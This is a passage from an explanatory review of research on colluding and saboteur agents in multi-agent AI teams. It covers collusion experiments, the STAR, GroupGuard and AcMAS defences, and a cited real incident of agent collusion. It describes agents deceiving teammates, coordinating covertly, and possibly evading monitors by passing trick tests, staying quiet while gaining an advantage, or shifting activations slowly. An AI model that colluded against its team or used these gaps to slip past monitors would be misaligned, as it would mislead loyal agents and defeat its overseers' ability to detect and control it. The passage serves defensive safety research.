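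It also isn't clear that the talk was sinister. In one published example, an agent tells its partner which task it wants, suggests one for the partner and adds that they should avoid duplicates, as a good teammate would. The scoring guide gives a 2 to coordination that "could be normal cooperation", so an average rise of half a point is weak evidence of a plot. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk.

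With GPT-4.1-mini, they ran 50 trials instead of 10 and did find a significant rise of 2.18 in the advantage. They had picked this model because it already looked collusive in the first round, and they treat the result as exploratory.

Agents instructed to collude often failed as well. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper", because the agents discuss a scheme in text but don't carry it out in their choices. With Kimi-K2 in the ticket task, the colluders gained little even when they were allowed to choose first. They didn't take the better tickets available, apparently because the model was bad at colluding rather than because it was loyal. Prompts that urged deception and manipulation gave the colluders a smaller advantage than a plain request to maximise their joint reward.

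Monitoring only the conversations would therefore raise many alarms about plans that have no effect. Monitoring only the outcomes has the opposite problem, since agents can gain an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

### Correcting sentences

Luo and colleagues' defence, STAR, checks the messages that agents write. A language model splits each message into sentences, marks each one as true or false with a confidence, and rewrites those marked false. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidences for its sentences marked false, so two such sentences with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 1.3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the other agents see the corrected message and the suspect loses its vote.

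Across all models and question sets, STAR raised the share of correct answers by an average of 36.8 percentage points. Most of the gain came from correcting messages. With GPT-5-Nano on common-sense questions under the adaptive attack, the team got 8% right with no defence, 16.5% when STAR only removed suspects' votes, 50.25% when it only corrected messages, and 59.5% when it did both. The checking roughly doubled the text the models had to process.

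These gains are partly due to the use of quiz questions, because the checker more or less has to know the answer to correct a false statement about one. In Luo and colleagues' worked example, the corrected sentence almost reveals the answer. A better comparison would include the same checker in the undefended team as an ordinary member. The reported detection accuracy of over 70% is the share of traitors that STAR caught, and it does not measure how many loyal agents STAR accused.

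### Watching who supports whom

GroupGuard's defence looks at relationships instead of facts. A monitoring agent labels each message as support, questioning or plain information, and draws a graph of who supports and attacks whom. It then looks for small groups whose members praise each other heavily and attack outsiders. For one type of attack, the suspicion score of a group $C$ is

$$\alpha\,S_{\text{loyalty}}(C) + (1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{aggression}}(C),$$

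where the loyalty score measures support within the group, the aggression score measures attacks on dissenters, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

Monitoring could mistake honest agents for traitors, because two honest agents who both know the right answer will also support each other and question the rest. For the false-consensus script with DeepSeek, monitoring alone was 63.4% accurate. If accuracy counts each agent separately, a detector that labeled all five agents loyal would score 60%.

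GroupGuard therefore gives suspects a second test, a multiple-choice question designed to tempt a saboteur into a harmful answer. This raised the accuracy to 83.2%. G-Safeguard, a detector that uses a trained graph neural network, scored 82.4% on the same attack, so GroupGuard's main advantage is that it needs no training. When a suspect fails the test, GroupGuard cuts the suspect's outgoing links. A traitor that recognised the test could presumably pick the innocent answer, and Tao and colleagues leave attackers that adapt their disguise to future work.

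### Reading an agent's internal activity

*When Agents Go Rogue* ignores the text and reads the numbers inside the language model as it writes. The method, AcMAS, records the activations of the model's final layer during normal work and averages them into a prototype $\mu$. During a task, it measures how far an agent's activation vector $h$ points away from the prototype:

$$\delta = 1 - \cos(h, \mu).$$

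It flags the agent if $\delta$ is above 0.12. It then pushes the activations back towards normal and has the model write its answer again:

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda(\mu - h), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\delta - 0.12}{0.35 - 0.12},$$

with $\lambda$ kept between 0 and 1. For an agent with $\delta = 0.2$, this moves the activations about 35% of the way to the prototype.

The tests used hidden instructions, misleading tool outputs and false memories. Results were measured by F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. When the agents worked in rounds, AcMAS scored 0.93 to 0.95 and G-Safeguard scored 0.69 to 0.74. When the agents worked at their own pace, G-Safeguard's score fell to between 0.41 and 0.46, while AcMAS's hardly changed.

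Correcting an agent also avoids the withdrawal loss of excluding it. In one task, five specialists each did a different step in answering a question. The team produced an answer, right or wrong, 96% of the time with AcMAS, but only 68% of the time when G-Safeguard cut off suspects.

This approach needs the model's internal data, so it works only for models that the operator runs. It suits cases where a loyal agent has read a malicious document. It is less useful if the traitor belongs to an outside participant, who has no reason to report its activations honestly. The paper also leaves open what happens if an attacker shifts the activations a little at a time.

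### What applies to trained control policies

In both kinds of team, voting and averaging follow the same arithmetic, the harm a traitor can do depends on its role, and excluding a member whose work the others need hurts the team.

The damage figures don't transfer well between the StarCraft and language-model experiments. A StarCraft traitor trains against its victims over many battles until it finds an attack that works, whereas most language-model saboteurs are only instructed to sabotage, and the Colosseum results suggest that such agents can be quite clumsy. The harm measured in the language-model experiments is therefore probably further below the worst case. An attacker could train a language model against a fixed team of other models, much as attackers do with frozen StarCraft teams, and the trained model might be far more persuasive than any of these prompted saboteurs.

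Some of the defences also depend on language. Nobody can fact-check a learned message such as 0.9, and a drone can't answer a trick question. Loyal language models can compare a claim with their broad general knowledge, whereas a trained control policy has only its observations and learned behaviour. A version of AcMAS is conceivable for control policies, since they also have internal activations, but it has been tested only on language models. Conversely, the certified defence could work for language models if each agent answered several times with different groups of messages, but this would require many more model calls.

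### An incident outside these test teams

Nakamura and colleagues argue that language-model agents that coordinate through message boards may collude on a goal other than the team's. They point to a real hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, citing an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The report examines how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

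Nakamura and colleagues cite the incident as a sign that collusion is a practical risk, but they don't describe it as a case of a hidden traitor misleading loyal teammates. The language-model experiments all used test teams, so none of the measured damage comes from a deployed team. Luo and colleagues say they haven't yet tried more complex real-world applications.
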